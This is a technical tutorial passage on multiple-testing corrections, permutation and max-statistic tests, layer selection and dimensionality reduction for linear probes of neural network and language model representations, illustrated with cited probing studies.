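With 100 labels and $\alpha = 0.05$, Bonferroni and Holm need at least 1,999 shuffles to reject any hypothesis. BH needs as many when only one label has a small p-value, and the researcher usually has to plan for that case. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, estimate that testing $M$ hypotheses separately takes about $M^2/\alpha$ shuffled analyses in total, which is 200,000 for 100 labels.

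These minimums leave no margin. Suppose infinitely many shuffles would give a label a p-value of 0.0003, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005. With 1,999 shuffles, the label passes only if no shuffled score reaches the observed one, which happens about 55% of the time. With 19,999 shuffles, it passes if at most nine shuffled scores do, which happens about 92% of the time.

More shuffles do not help when the data allow only a few distinct ones. In one experiment, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad compared five knowledge subjects with five reasoning subjects. Ten subjects can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so no p-value can be below 1/126, or 0.0079. For any of a model's 96, 180 or 192 sites (three readings per layer) to be significant after BH correction, at least 16, 29 or 31 sites, respectively, have to reach that minimum.

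BH found 81, 70, 0, 92 and 88 significant sites in the five models. The zero, for Qwen 3.5 9B, is weaker evidence of absence than it looks, because up to 15 of the model's 96 sites could have had the smallest possible p-value without BH finding any of them significant. The main experiment used 16 subjects, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 0.00016, so even a single site out of 192 can remain significant after correction.

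### Stopping early

A label whose score lies in the middle of its null distribution does not need 20,000 shuffles. But the researcher can't stop as soon as the p-value drops below the threshold, because at the 0.05 level a label with no association already has a 5% chance of being significant after 19 shuffles, and every later check adds another chance of a false positive.

One safe rule is to stop only when the remaining shuffles cannot change the decision. *AdaFCP* (2026), a method for detecting changes in industrial data, does this by calculating the lowest and highest p-values still possible. With 499 planned shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, the test can stop without a discovery once 25 shuffled scores have matched or exceeded the observed score. It can stop with a discovery only after 475 shuffled scores have fallen below it, so it skips at most 24 shuffles for each label that turns out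 significant.

Besag and Clifford's sequential test, which Fischer and colleagues build on, stops once $h$ shuffled scores have matched or exceeded the observed one. If that happens at shuffle $t$, the p-value is $h/t$. If it hasn't happened after $B$ shuffles, the usual formula applies. With $h = 10$ and a maximum of 19,999 shuffles, a label with no association needs about 86 shuffles on average. A hundred such labels need about 8,600 in total, compared with two million if each ran all 19,999.

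Labels with strong associations would still run to the maximum. Fischer and colleagues let them stop early too, by assuming the worst about the shuffles not yet run. If $L_t$ of the first $t$ shuffled scores have reached the observed one, and every further one did so as well, the count would reach $h$ after another $h - L_t$ shuffles. The p-value at that point is

$$p_t = \frac{h}{t + h - L_t}$$

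and the researcher can stop and report it at any time. With $h = 10$ and a cut-off of 0.05, a label with no such scores can stop after 190 shuffles. Under BH, the cut-off rises with the number of significant labels. If 30 of the 100 labels pass, the cut-off is 0.015 and a label with no such scores needs 657 shuffles. A label that passes alone needs 19,990.

Early stopping keeps the guarantees of Bonferroni and Holm, which hold under any dependence between tests. For BH with early stopping, Fischer and colleagues prove control of the FDR if the p-values that infinitely many shuffles would give are independent. They also prove it for positively dependent p-values when the formula above is used, but have only a heuristic argument for their other stopping rules in that case.

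*Detection of mean changes in partially observed functional data* (2025) uses a sequential method by Gandy that limits the probability of reaching a different decision from the one infinitely many shuffles would give. This *resampling risk* is in addition to the test's ordinary false-positive rate.

### Estimating p-values below the floor

Another way to save shuffles is to fit a curve to the highest shuffled scores and extrapolate. The usual curve is the generalized Pareto distribution, which extreme-value theory recommends for the part of a distribution above a high threshold $u$. If $k$ of the $B$ shuffled scores exceed $u$, the estimated p-value is

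$$p \approx \frac{k}{B}\left(1 + \frac{\xi\,(T_{\text{obs}} - u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where the shuffled scores above $u$ determine the scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$. When $\xi$ is negative, the curve ends at a finite score, and any observed score beyond that point gets a p-value of zero. This is a real concern for probes, because accuracy, AUC and $R^2$ cannot exceed 1 and bounded scores tend to give negative shapes.

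Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026), in *permApprox*, simulated comparisons of two groups whose means differed by one standard deviation. With 50 observations per group and 1,000 shuffles, the standard fit gave a p-value of zero in nearly half of the simulations. Their method, which forces the curve to extend beyond the observed score, gave no zeros. Its p-values were closer to the exact ones than those of the other methods, though somewhat too large in big samples.

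Peschel and colleagues extrapolate only when the counted p-value is below twice the significance level, and they keep the counted value if the curve fits badly. But the extrapolated value still depends on an assumption about scores more extreme than any the shuffles produced, and it lacks the exact guarantee of a counted p-value. Their simulations used t-tests and rank tests, not cross-validated probes. With 999 shuffles, I would trust an extrapolated value of 0.0004 more than one of 0.000001. Extrapolation also can't help an experiment with 126 possible groupings, because the method starts with at least 250 scores in the tail.

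### Shuffling all the labels together

The labels in the running example form a table with 200 rows, one per person, and 100 columns, one per label. A *joint shuffle* reorders whole rows, so each person's 100 labels stay together but move to another person's representation. This breaks only the link between the labels and the representations, so depression and anxiety scores, for example, remain correlated.

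Shuffling each column separately would also give a valid p-value for each label. But depression and anxiety would become unrelated in the shuffled data, so the researcher could not see how often chance produces high scores for both at once.

The reordering has to be valid for every label in the table. For example, if participants contribute several recordings each and some labels are diagnoses, the researcher should reorder whole participants. Joint shuffling also works well with the shortcut for ridge probes, because a single matrix multiplication per shuffle gives the held-out predictions for all 100 labels if they share one random split into folds.

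### The maximum-statistic test

Westfall and Young's test, published in 1993, uses joint shuffles to control the family-wise error rate.

1. Run the analysis on the real labels and record a score $T_j$ for each label $j$.
2. Shuffle the rows of the label table jointly.
3. Rerun the whole analysis for every label and record only the highest score, $M_b$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $B$ maxima.
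5. Calculate an adjusted p-value for each label:

$$\tilde{p}_j = \frac{1 + \#\{b : M_b \ge T_j\}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose one label has an AUC of 0.66, and in 24 of 999 shuffles the best of the 100 labels reaches 0.66 or more. The adjusted p-value is 25/1000, or 0.025. It already accounts for the 100 labels, so the researcher compares it directly with 0.05. The smallest possible p-value therefore no longer has to shrink as more labels are tested.

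Ahveninen, Uluç and colleagues used the test on a much larger family in *Spectrotemporal content of human auditory working memory represented in functional connectivity patterns* (2023). Twenty people each had to keep one of six sounds in mind during a brain scan. The researchers tried to identify the sound from 2,500 patterns of correlated activity between brain regions. They shuffled the sound labels 500 times and each time recorded the highest average accuracy among all the patterns.

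Seven patterns were significant. The best had 26% accuracy, compared with 17% for chance, and an adjusted p-value of 0.002. With separate p-values from the same 500 shuffles, BH would have yielded either no significant patterns or at least 100. Bonferroni would have required 49,999 shuffles.

The test also uses the correlations between labels. The table shows the p-value a single label needs to pass the test, assuming 100 labels, normally distributed scores and the same correlation between every pair of scores. The last column gives the power to detect a label whose score averages three standard deviations above chance.

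| Correlation between scores | Single-label p-value needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, any correlation | 0.0005 | 39% |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.0012 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.0043 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 0.0089 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 91% |

The gain is large only when the labels are strongly correlated, because scores correlate less than labels do. For the simple score $\sum_i y_i \hat{u}_i$ used with ridge probes, if two labels have a correlation of $r$, their shuffled scores have a correlation of about $r^2$, because each label enters the score twice, in training and in testing. Labels that correlate at 0.7 therefore belong in the 0.5 row. For loosely related labels, the main advantage over Bonferroni is that the test needs fewer shuffles.

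The scores also need a common scale. The formula for the null distribution gives an AUC a standard deviation of 0.041 when 100 of the 200 people have a diagnosis, but 0.094 when only ten do. The rare diagnosis would by itself reach an AUC of 0.66 in more than 4% of shuffles. Without a common scale, the test would still be valid, but the rare label would produce many of the maxima and make it harder for common labels to reach significance.

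*Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) describes a version that puts all tests on one scale by recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the highest score. If the p-values also come from shuffles, the number of shuffles again limits how small an adjusted p-value can be. With 999 shuffles and 100 independent labels, at least one label reaches the smallest possible p-value, 0.001, in about 10% of shuffles, so no adjusted p-value could fall below about 0.1. A fix that needs less computation is to subtract each label's mean score and divide by its standard deviation before taking the maximum. The researcher should calculate the mean and standard deviation from the observed and shuffled scores together, so that every score is treated the same way.

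### When some associations are real

If no label is associated with the representation, the observed maximum is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled maxima, so the false-positive rate is at most 5%. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) calls this *weak control*. Researchers usually need *strong control*, which limits false positives among the remaining labels when some associations are real.

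Suppose 30 of the 100 labels have real associations. A false positive occurs if the best of the other 70 scores is high enough to pass. In every shuffle, the best of all 100 scores is at least as high as the best of those 70, so the test is at least as strict as one based on the 70 alone. It therefore controls the error rate as long as shuffling reproduces the joint distribution of the 70 scores.

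Corradini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing*, give an exact condition that ensures this. The labels without associations must be jointly exchangeable, not just individually. For example, a representation might encode whether a person has exactly one of anxiety and depression. If anxiety and depression are independent and each affects half the people, the representation is unrelated to either label alone but is related to the pair. A joint shuffle breaks that relation, so the correlations between the shuffled scores may differ from those between the real ones. Bonferroni does not need joint exchangeability, because it relies only on each label's own p-value.

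Their proof also requires each label's score to depend only on that label. Training a separate probe for each label satisfies this, but training a single network to predict all 100 labels does not, because a real association with one label can change the shared weights and so the scores of the others. Choosing one layer for all labels by their average score causes the same problem.

Including the 30 real associations in the maximum makes the test stricter than necessary for the other labels. A *step-down* version partly corrects this. The researcher ranks the labels by observed score and compares the top label with the maximum over all 100, the second with the maximum over the other 99, and so on, stopping at the first label that fails. This needs no new shuffles and still finds every association that the basic test finds.

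Ties reduce power somewhat when a score can take only a few values. With 200 inputs, accuracy moves in steps of half a percentage point, so the maximum in many shuffles may equal the one in the real data, and the formula counts all of these ties, which raises the label's p-value. Corradini and colleagues break such ties by comparing the second-highest scores as well. Their procedure also controls the family-wise error rate and makes every discovery that the step-down test would make.

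### Choosing the best layer

A researcher who probes 12 layers for one diagnosis and reports the best result has taken the maximum of 12 scores. To correct for this, the researcher can shuffle the diagnosis labels, refit the probe at all 12 layers, record the highest score, and repeat. In each round, every layer has to use the same shuffled labels so that the maxima reflect the similarity between neighboring layers, which usually makes the correction milder than dividing 0.05 by 12.

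With 100 labels, the researcher can do this for each label and apply BH to the 100 resulting p-values. BH then corrects for 100 tests instead of 1,200, so 1,999 shuffles are again enough for a single label to pass the correction on its own. To report which layers encode which labels, the researcher would instead take the maximum over all 1,200 label-layer combinations.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* shows why the shuffled analysis has to repeat the choice of layer. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers to medical questions. They tested every second layer of four language models and chose the best layer using the same test data they reported AUC on.

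With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers. The best layer for each of the 16 combinations of model and writing style averaged 0.557, and the highest reached 0.622. The 0.557 average is the fairer comparison for the results with real labels, which also come from the best layer. Those averaged between 0.70 and 0.78 depending on the style, so the probes probably did detect correctness. But a comparison with 0.488 would have made even an ordinary best-layer AUC of 0.60 look impressive. The study gives only one shuffled value per combination, which is too few for a p-value.

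The researcher can avoid the correction by choosing the layer on separate data. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto did this when they applied their probes to other datasets, keeping the layer they had chosen on the original one. They also report that choosing a new layer for each dataset raised the AUC by 0.01 to 0.02 on 500 questions from MMLU and by 0.01 to 0.06 on 100 reformatted questions from another exam. Some of this gain may be real, since the best layer can differ between datasets, but chance is likely to contribute more when there are fewer questions.

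### Many significant sites without a significant maximum

Correcting each site's p-value and testing the best site can give different answers. In their main experiment, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad measured how far apart the activations for knowledge and reasoning questions are at each site. Their measure, the *mean-shift ratio*, is the squared distance between the two group means divided by the sum of the within-group variances. They recalculated it for all 12,870 groupings of the 16 subjects.

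| Model | Sites significant after BH | p-value of the largest ratio | p-value of the number of significant sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 90 of 96 | 0.0721 | 0.00155 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 95 of 96 | 0.00435 | 0.00684 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 95 of 96 | 0.00109 | 0.00311 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 191 of 192 | 0.000777 | 0.00124 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 150 of 180 | 0.0145 | 0.00824 |

In OLMo, 90 of the 96 sites were significant after BH, but the largest ratio was not significant under the maximum-statistic test. BH uses p-values that compare each site with the same site under other groupings of the subjects. For 90 sites to pass, each needs a p-value of about 0.047 or less, which is only moderate evidence. The maximum-statistic test compares OLMo's largest ratio, 0.221, with the largest ratio at any site under each grouping, and in 7.2% of the groupings at least one site reached 0.221.

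These results are compatible because the ratio's null distribution differs between sites. Some sites can have a high ratio for almost any grouping of the subjects, and most of the maxima come from those sites. A site with a narrower null distribution can be significant on its own with a ratio far below the largest. The 90 results also come from the same 16 subjects passing through one network, so they are not independent.

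To test the number of significant sites directly, the researchers treated each grouping as if it were the real one and counted its significant sites. Only about 20 of the 12,870 groupings, including the real one, had 90 or more. OLMo therefore has an unusually widespread difference between knowledge and reasoning questions, but no site with an unusually large mean-shift ratio.

A probe can still detect the difference. For each grouping, the researchers chose the site with the largest ratio and fitted a probe only there, which took far less computation than fitting probes at all 96 sites. With the real grouping, the probe on OLMo reached a macro-F1 of 0.781 (p = 0.00155). This test accounts for the choice of site, but its score measures how well the probe classifies questions from unseen subjects, not how large the ratio is.

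The result for the largest ratio also depends on how the ratio is defined. When the researchers adjusted it for correlations between the activations, OLMo's p-value fell below 0.001, and the best site moved from the fourth layer to the seventh, 21st or 22nd, depending on how the adjustment was set. A significant maximum is evidence that at least one site encodes the label, but not that the chosen site encodes it better than the runner-up.

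## How dimensionality reduction changes what a probe can detect

A representation with 768 coordinates has more directions than 200 inputs can determine, and many researchers therefore compress it before fitting a probe. The compression method affects the power of every test, and can raise it for some labels while lowering it for others.

### Principal component analysis

PCA replaces the 768 coordinates with new ones, ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. The researcher subtracts the mean representation $\bar{h}$ from every input's representation and computes the covariance matrix

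$$C = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - \bar{h})(h_i - \bar{h})^\top$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix, $v_1, v_2, \dots$, are the principal directions. Each has an eigenvalue $\gamma_j$, which is the variance of the inputs along that direction, and the researcher sorts them from largest to smallest. Input $i$'s score on component $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = v_j^\top (h_i - \bar{h})$$

The first principal component is the direction along which the inputs vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Keeping $k$ components means giving the probe only each input's scores on the first $k$. Scores on different components are uncorrelated. With 200 inputs, at most 199 components have any variance.

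A linear probe on the components is still a linear probe on the representation. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, give the conversion. If a probe has weights $w_z$ on the $k$ components, the same outputs come from a probe on the original coordinates with weights

$$w = V_k w_z$$

and an adjusted offset, where the columns of $V_k$ are the first $k$ principal directions. Every direction perpendicular to those $k$ gets a weight of zero. PCA therefore limits which directions a probe can use before the probe has seen a single label.

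### Why high variance need not mean relevance

The leading components reflect whatever makes the inputs differ most. In brain scans that may be the scanner used, and in text it may be the topic or prompt length. But how well a direction separates two classes depends on the distance between the class means relative to the spread within each class.

Suppose a diagnosis shifts the mean by 4 units along direction A, and the standard deviation within each diagnostic group is 8. Along direction B, it shifts the mean by 1 unit, and the within-group standard deviation is 0.5. Direction A accounts for more than 99% of the combined variance, so PCA ranks it first. With equally large classes and normally distributed scores, a probe on A alone is right 60% of the time and a probe on B alone is right 84% of the time.

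For two classes with the same within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class means. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight on directions with a large spread within classes.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked 784 factual questions of Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 2,048 activations per layer. Kazei trained probes to predict, from the activations just before the answer, whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly. The difference between the mean activations for refusals and wrong answers had 96% of its length in the plane of the first two principal components. The probe's direction had only 47% of its length there, because the wrong answers also varied most widely in that plane.

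The leading components were still informative, however. A probe on the first two alone was 86.9% accurate, compared with 89.4% for a 16-component probe at its best layer and 73.2% for always predicting that the answer is wrong. High-variance directions may carry information about some labels but not others, so each label has to be checked separately.

### Power with 10 to 100 components

Keeping more components makes it less likely that the probe misses the signal, but it also gives the probe more noise to fit. An F-test shows the size of both effects. Take a continuous label from the running example, such as a memory score, and regress it on $k$ components without a penalty. The test statistic is

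$$F = \frac{\hat{R}^2 / k}{(1 - \hat{R}^2)/(n - k - 1)}$$

where $\hat{R}^2$ is the share of the label's variance that the regression explains in the same 200 people. For a given $k$, a higher $\hat{R}^2$ always means a higher $F$, so a permutation test on $\hat{R}^2$ gives nearly the same p-value when the label is roughly normal. Tests on held-out scores have somewhat different power but face the same trade-off.

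Suppose the representation truly explains 10% of the label's variance, and the $k$ components contain all of that signal. The statistic then follows a noncentral F distribution with $k$ and $n-k-1$ degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of

$$\frac{nR^2}{1 - R^2} = \frac{200 \times 0.10}{0.90} \approx 22.2$$

The noncentrality measures the total strength of the signal and does not depend on $k$, but the noise does. For a label with no association, a regression on 10 components explains on average about 5% of the variance in the data it was fit to, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A regression on 100 components explains about 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The real signal raises these averages to about 15% and 55%, which is an increase of more than four standard deviations with 10 components but only one with 100.

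The table gives the resulting power for a label whose signal lies entirely in the first 10 components, then for one whose signal lies entirely in component 40. The 0.0005 level is the Bonferroni threshold for 100 labels.

| Components kept | Signal in first 10, level 0.05 | Signal in first 10, level 0.0005 | Signal in component 40, level 0.05 | Signal in component 40, level 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
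| 10 | 91% | 43% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 79% | 22% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 100 | 26% | 1% | 26% | 1% |

With 10 or 20 components, the test cannot detect the second label, which comes out significant only as often as a label with no association would. Collecting more data would not help, because the probe never receives component 40.

Adding components reduces a probe's power unless they explain much more of the variance in the label. Going from 10 components to 50 keeps the power at 91% only if the true $R^2$ rises from 0.10 to about 0.19.

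Suppose a study of 100 labels uses the same $k$ for every label. Ten body measurements have their signal in the first 10 components, ten psychiatric scores have theirs in component 40, and all 20 have a true $R^2$ of 0.10. With 10 components and Bonferroni correction, the researcher can expect about four significant body measurements and no psychiatric scores. This difference would result from the choice of $k$ and would not show that the representation encodes the body better than the mind. With 50 components, the tests have equal power for both groups, but the researcher can expect only about one significant label in total.

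### Alternatives to a fixed number of components

Researchers can also limit a probe's flexibility in other ways, which preserve different aspects of the representation.

| Method | What it preserves | What a linear probe can then read |
|---|---|---|
| PCA with fixed $k$ | The $k$ directions of greatest variance | Labels encoded along those directions |
| PCA with a variance threshold | Enough leading directions to reach, say, 95% of the variance | The same, but with a $k$ that depends on the data |
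| Ridge regression on all coordinates | Every direction, with low-variance ones shrunk most | Any linear association, though weakly in low-variance directions |
| Random projection | Approximate distances between inputs, if enough dimensions remain | A diluted version of most associations |
| UMAP | Which inputs are close neighbors | Labels that differ between clusters of inputs |
| Sparse-autoencoder units | What the autoencoder can reconstruct | Labels that follow one or a few units |

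The number of components that a 95% variance threshold keeps depends on how quickly the variance falls off. With 199 components, the threshold keeps 11 if the variance of component $j$ is proportional to $1/j^2$, and 149 if it is proportional to $1/j$. For a label whose signal lies in the first 10 components, power at the 0.05 level is about 90% in the first case and 14% in the second. Since the fall-off can differ between layers, a label may be significant in one layer and not in another simply because the threshold kept fewer components in the first.

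**Ridge regression.** The ridge penalty, $\lambda$, can limit a probe that uses all 768 coordinates. In terms of components, ridge multiplies the ordinary regression coefficient on component $j$ by

$$\frac{(n-1)\gamma_j}{(n-1)\gamma_j + \lambda}$$

PCA followed by ordinary regression keeps the coefficients on the first $k$ components and sets the rest to zero, whereas ridge regression shrinks them all by different amounts. If component $j$ has variance proportional to $1/j$ and the penalty halves the coefficient on component 10, ridge multiplies the coefficient by 0.91 for component 1, 0.20 for component 40 and 0.09 for component 100. These factors add up to about 30 over all 199 components, so the probe is roughly as flexible as an ordinary regression on 30 components, but it can still use component 40. Researchers can tune the penalty separately for each label, so that flexibility differs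 between labels, provided they repeat the tuning after every shuffle.

Rescaling also matters when a probe combines PCA with a penalty. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad standardized the components after PCA, which gives component 40 the same variance as component 1, so the penalty no longer suppresses component 40 more. Kazei standardized the activations before PCA but not the components afterwards. That stops a few activations with large values from dominating the leading components, but the penalty still suppresses the later ones most. Two probes described as "PCA and a regularized linear probe" may therefore differ in how well they can detect the same label.

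Random projection multiplies the representation by a matrix of random numbers chosen without looking at the data. If the representation varied equally in all 768 directions, ten random dimensions would keep on average 10/768, or 1.3%, of every label's $R^2$. An $R^2$ of 0.10 would shrink to 0.0013, so hardly any labels would be detectable. Real representations vary much more in some directions than in others, and those high-variance directions dominate every random dimension. Random projection to a few dimensions is therefore a poor way to recover a signal in principal component 40, although it can save computation when hundreds of dimensions remain.

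UMAP links each input to its nearest neighbors, then arranges the inputs in a few dimensions so that neighbors stay close together. This mapping is nonlinear and does not preserve directions. If a diagnosis shifts patients' representations slightly in the same direction, UMAP may move patients in one cluster to the left and patients in another upwards, so a linear probe has no consistent direction to find.

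In *Embedding Java Classes with code2vec*, Compton, Frank and colleagues (2020) used a network's vectors for program code as inputs to standard classifiers, and found that reducing the vectors with UMAP first harmed accuracy. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) grouped images by their representations, without using labels, and compared PCA, UMAP, the related method PaCMAP and no reduction. UMAP worked best with most clustering methods, and keeping 5 dimensions or 200 made little difference. The two findings are compatible because clustering depends on which inputs are close together, which is what UMAP preserves.

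**Sparse autoencoders.** *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders with eight units per original coordinate and an average of 64 units active per input. A 768-dimensional representation therefore gets 6,144 units, each active for about 1% of inputs on average. In the running example, 1% is two people, which is too few for a probe to learn from, though units that are active more often are easier to use.

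An autoencoder also loses information. Vilars and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced 80% to 95% of the variance in the representations, depending on the network. Kazei used an autoencoder trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to analyze the instruction-tuned version, where it reproduced only about half the variance. A probe on the autoencoder's units may miss a label encoded in the lost part, even if a probe on the original representation detects it.

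### Studies that compared reductions

Yao and colleagues probed language models for the difference between rhetorical and information-seeking questions. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, and kept 64 principal components in their main analyses. Using the full representation instead changed the AUC by less than one percentage point across models and layers.

But they show this comparison only for the difference-of-means probe, which scores each input along the line between the two class means. This probe makes little use of low-variance components even when PCA keeps them. If the classes are equally large, their means can differ on a component with variance $\gamma_j$ by at most twice its standard deviation, $2\sqrt{\gamma_j}$. The component contributes the squared difference times $\gamma_j$ to the variance of the probe's scores, so it contributes at most $4\gamma_j^2$.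 If one component has a tenth of another's variance, its maximum contribution is a hundredth as large.

Logistic probes do not have this limitation, as Kazei's 47% and 96% illustrate. Yao and colleagues argue that 64 components are enough for logistic probes too, because the 64th explains well below 1% of the variance and later ones explain even less. But many small components can together explain much of the variance. The Reddit training set has 384 questions, which allows up to 383 components. If the last 319 explained 0.1% each, they would account for 32% of the variance. The logistic probes worked well on 64 components, with an AUC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on the Twitter data, but they might score higher on the full representation.

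In the main analysis, Kazei trained logistic regression probes on 16 components, with five-fold cross-validation at each of 29 layers. Kazei repeated this with 4, 8, 32, 48 and 64 components for each of the main labels, including whether the answer was correct and whether the model refused. For every label, the accuracy at the best layer varied by no more than five percentage points across these component counts.

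Five points is small compared with the refusal probe's 16-point advantage over always guessing the more common class, but a change of that size could erase some of the paper's other margins. The probe for correct answers beat the best predictor based on the question alone by only 2.4 points, and by 3.0 points on questions about events before the model's training cutoff. Taking the best of 29 layers for each number of components may also hide larger changes at individual layers.

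The same study shows that discarding most of a direction does not always hurt a probe. One autoencoder unit, which promotes the word "As" at the start of a refusal, separated refusals from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.895 by itself. The first 16 principal components captured at most 14% of the squared length of its direction, but adding the unit to the 16-component probe did not change the probe's AUC of 0.944. Leading components have much higher variance than later ones, so they can account for most of the variation along a direction even when they capture little of its squared length. The probe probably already had the unit's information about refusals.

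Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad compared activations with prompt text and found no significant advantage for activations with either 64 components or a 95% variance threshold. They first reduced the activations and the text features to 64 components each and fitted the same classifier to both, so that neither had more flexibility. The activations' advantage in macro-F1 was 0.017 to 0.070 across the five models, with p-values from 0.177 to 0.440. When they kept 95% of the variance in the activations, the advantage was 0.025 to 0.050, with p-values from 0.257 to 0.466.

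This agreement is weak evidence that the reduction does not matter, because two analyses with little power will usually both find nothing significant. With 64 components, the 95th percentile of the advantage across all groupings of the subjects was between 0.108 and 0.129, so an advantage had to be at least that large to reach the 0.05 level, and none was close.

Vilars and colleagues compared principal components with autoencoder units. They ran 112,056 small patches of tissue through 11 image networks, eight trained on pathology slides and three on everyday photographs. The labels were 52 cell types, located by the activity of their marker genes. For each network and cell type, they looked for the single unit whose activation best followed those cells across the tissue, penalizing units that also followed other cell types.

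They ran this analysis once with autoencoder units merged into 3,000 groups and once with 768 principal components, each split into a positive and a negative half. After Holm correction over the 55 pairs of networks, 32 pairs differed significantly with the autoencoder and 31 with the principal components. All 24 pairs of a pathology network and a photograph network were significant with both methods. Among the other 31 pairs, eight were significant with the autoencoder and seven with the principal components, but the totals do not show whether these were the same pairs.

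The ranking of the networks changed more than one would expect from those totals. Virchow, a pathology network, came first with the autoencoder and fifth with principal components. Scores were also lower with principal components, but part of the difference may be because each score is the best unit's score and there were half as many units to choose from.

### Stable averages and unstable lists of labels

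None of these studies compared which labels were significant under each reduction. Their results for individual labels and inputs suggest that the significant labels could differ even when average performance barely changes.

The closest evidence is the pathology benchmark's scores for single cell types. For tumor cells resembling the brain's glial cells, Virchow scored 0.70 with the autoencoder and 0.65 with principal components. For smooth muscle cells, it scored 0.56 with the autoencoder and 0.08 with principal components. For a type of natural killer cell, it scored 0.00 with the autoencoder and 0.08 with principal components. These scores show that switching methods affects labels unequally, but they are for single units and do not show what a probe on all 768 components would find.

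Vilars and colleagues also fitted a conventional probe, a ridge regression on 256 principal components, and tested it on held-out tissue sections. Across the 27 cell types suitable for this test, the probe and the autoencoder ranked the 11 networks similarly overall, with a Kendall correlation of 0.82. But for individual cell types, the two methods often ranked the eight pathology networks differently, with a median rank correlation of about 0.3.

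In all eight pathology networks, an autoencoder group detected hormone-producing cells of the pancreas better than the probe did, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.71 compared with 0.09 to 0.34. This comparison favors the autoencoder, because the researchers chose its best group on the same tissue they scored it on, while the probe had to predict new sections. The gap therefore doesn't establish that PCA discarded the signal.

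Even repeating the same reduction can change the result for a label. An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, and Vilars and colleagues trained five autoencoders for each network. Across the five, the standard deviation of a network's overall score was 0.003 to 0.014, while that of its score for a single cell type averaged 0.025. The network CHIEF scored from 0.14 to 0.43 for pancreatic cells, apparently because only some of its autoencoders learned a unit dedicated to those cells. PCA does not vary randomly in this way if the inputs stay the same.

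Yao and colleagues found a similar discrepancy at the level of individual questions. On the Reddit data, the difference-of-means probe and the trained probes had similar AUCs. But when the researchers compared the fifth of the questions that each probe rated most rhetorical, the two sets shared only about 40% of their questions, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Similar scores can therefore come from different directions in the representation, and dimensionality reduction may preserve one direction and remove another.

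Small changes in a score can change which labels are significant because significance depends on a sharp threshold. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases and a realistic standard deviation of 0.049, an AUC of 0.585 has a p-value of about 0.04, while an AUC of 0.575 has a p-value of about 0.06. This drop of one percentage point would look negligible in a comparison of average accuracy, but it makes the label nonsignificant even before any correction.

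## Fitting and choosing the reduction without invalidating the test

A researcher who compresses a representation must choose which inputs to fit the reduction on and, often, which of several reductions to keep. If these choices depend on the labels, they can make the p-values invalid.

### Label-blind and label-using reductions

PCA, UMAP, random projection and sparse autoencoders are normally *label-blind*: they compute the new features from the representations alone. A *label-using* reduction also needs the label. The simplest example is keeping the features that correlate most strongly with it. Discriminant analysis, which projects the representation onto directions that separate the classes, needs to know which inputs belong to which class. *Partial least squares* looks for directions that have a high covariance with the label, starting with

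$$w = \frac{X^\top y}{\|X^\top y\|}$$

where $X$ contains the centered representations, one per row, and $y$ the centered labels. Since $y$ appears in the formula, every shuffle gives a different direction.

Some steps are harder to classify. Keeping enough principal components for 95% of the variance is label-blind, but keeping the number that gives the best probe score is not, even though PCA itself ignores the labels. Adjusting for scanner differences with ComBat is label-blind unless the researcher sets it to preserve the difference between patients and controls. If someone fine-tuned the network to predict the diagnoses of the same 200 people, the representation depends on the labels, so a valid test would have to repeat the fine-tuning after every shuffle.

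### Fitting a label-blind reduction once

Suppose the researcher first fits PCA to all 200 inputs and stores the component scores in $Z$. The observed score is then $T(Z, y)$, and each shuffled score is $T(Z, y^{(b)})$. Refitting PCA after a shuffle would return the same $Z$, because shuffling the labels does not change the representations. The real and shuffled labels therefore go through the same procedure, so the p-value is valid, and the same fit can be used for all 100 labels.

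A reduction fitted without the labels also cannot make noise look predictive on average. If coin tosses determine a balanced yes-or-no label, the held-out labels are unrelated to anything PCA could have learned from the held-out representations, so the expected accuracy is 50%.

When there is a real association, however, the held-out score can be a biased estimate of the probe's performance on new inputs. In *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, Moscovich and Rosset (2019) disputed the claim in a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, that researchers can safely screen features without the labels before cross-validation. They also reviewed 20 papers in *Science* that used cross-validated predictions and found that seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first.

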